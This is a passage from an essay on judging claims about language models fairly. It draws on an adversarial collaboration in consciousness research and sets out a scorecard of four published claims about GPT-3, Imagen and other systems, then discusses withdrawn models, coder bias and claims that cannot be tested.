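In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree plan a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side's view. One of the largest so far tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory gives the main role to areas at the back.

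Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, and they mostly did not find that either. Some of each theory's other predictions held, and neither side gave up its theory.

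Both sides now have failed predictions on record from tests they had accepted as fair, though that may seem little for several years' work. Critics and defenders of language models could also agree on tests in advance. Webb and colleagues and their critics argued about analogies in a series of separate papers, and the experiment with GPT-4 left it unclear whether writing code or writing out the reasoning had made the difference. An opponent who had helped plan the experiment would probably have asked for a version that separated the two.

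The slow pace is a bigger problem for AI than for brain research, because a company may withdraw its model during five years of planning, while human brains will stay much the same.

### Four claims on one scorecard

Here is how two deflationary and two inflationary claims fare under the procedure.

| Claim | Scope | Test | Result | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary: "three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Every network trained only to predict text | One such network reliably adds numbers | Wrong, because GPT-3 did | A serious argument about meaning, but only five test runs |
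| Deflationary: truly solving compositionality is AI-complete (Vitor, 2022) | Every machine short of human-level AI | None agreed for "truly solving" | Set aside, although Vitor lost the bet | Tied a visible failure to a missing world model, without a test for one |
| Inflationary: GPT-3 can solve new kinds of analogy problem (Webb and colleagues, 2022) | One model | Problems invented for the study | Right for the original formats | Strong, because the digit grids were new |
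| Inflationary: Imagen can draw three of the five scenes (Alexander, 2022) | One model | The terms of the bet, with outside raters | Wrong according to Surge AI | Weak, because he changed the prompts and graded them himself |

One deflationary claim is wrong and one has no verdict, while the inflationary claims are split. If a scorer judged Vitor's claim by the lost bet, the deflationary side would have two failures out of two. The fourth step therefore changes the result as much as any of the tests do. Nobody chose these four claims by a rule fixed in advance or coded them blind, so the totals are not evidence about the two camps.

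The column for reasons also distinguishes between people with the same result. Bender and Koller were wrong, and so was Alexander, but Alexander could have avoided his mistake at the time by having someone else do the grading.

### Missing models, biased coders and dull claims

Scorers cannot retest many of the models because they are no longer available. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 in January 2024, so scorers have only saved answers to work from, such as those from the 157 tests by Marcus and Davis. This limits both camps, since nobody can run new prompts to show that an old failure was due to the wording or that an old success relied on a shortcut.

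A fair scorer would therefore mark many claims about GPT-3 "undecided". They could test a similar model that its developer has published, but the result would be indirect evidence at best. The problem is fairly easy to avoid for future claims. Authors can save every answer with the exact prompt and settings, and companies can keep old models available to researchers. Until they do, scorecards will cover models like GPT-2, which anyone can still run, better than the models that most people argued over.

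Another objection is that coders have interpretive defaults, which hiding the author's name does not remove. A coder with a deflationary default may take the sentence "the model has no grasp of numbers" as a point about understanding, which no test can refute, while one with an inflationary default may take it as a claim about doing sums, which GPT-3 has already refuted. A comment under *Assessing Kurzweil* makes the similar point that charitable readers will tend to count vague predictions as basically true.

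All coders have defaults, but a scorer can measure how much those defaults matter. Before the work begins, prospective coders could say how they would read a few invented examples. The scorer would then recruit equal numbers from both sides and publish each group's results separately. If one group finds the deflationary camp ahead and the other finds it behind, the result mostly reflects the coders' defaults. If both groups put the same camp ahead, the objection about defaults is much weaker. It also helps when graders disclose their opinions and interests, as Luu did before the audit of Zitron by describing past writing about AI and a few investments.

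The hardest objection to answer is that sorting removes the claims people care about. It is easy to test whether a network can add, or put a bell on a llama's tail, but the argument was about whether it understands anything, and sorting will set aside most claims about that. A scorecard that drops 80% of the texts' claims could be fair about the other 20% and still fail to address the dispute.

Reporting the share of claims that could be scored at least keeps readers from mistaking those claims for all of them. The scorer can also ask the people who made the rejected claims what result would change their minds. Some will name one, and their claims can return to the scorecard as predictions dated from the day they answered. Others will say, as Searle did, that no behaviour could count as evidence, and their claims must stay off the scorecard.
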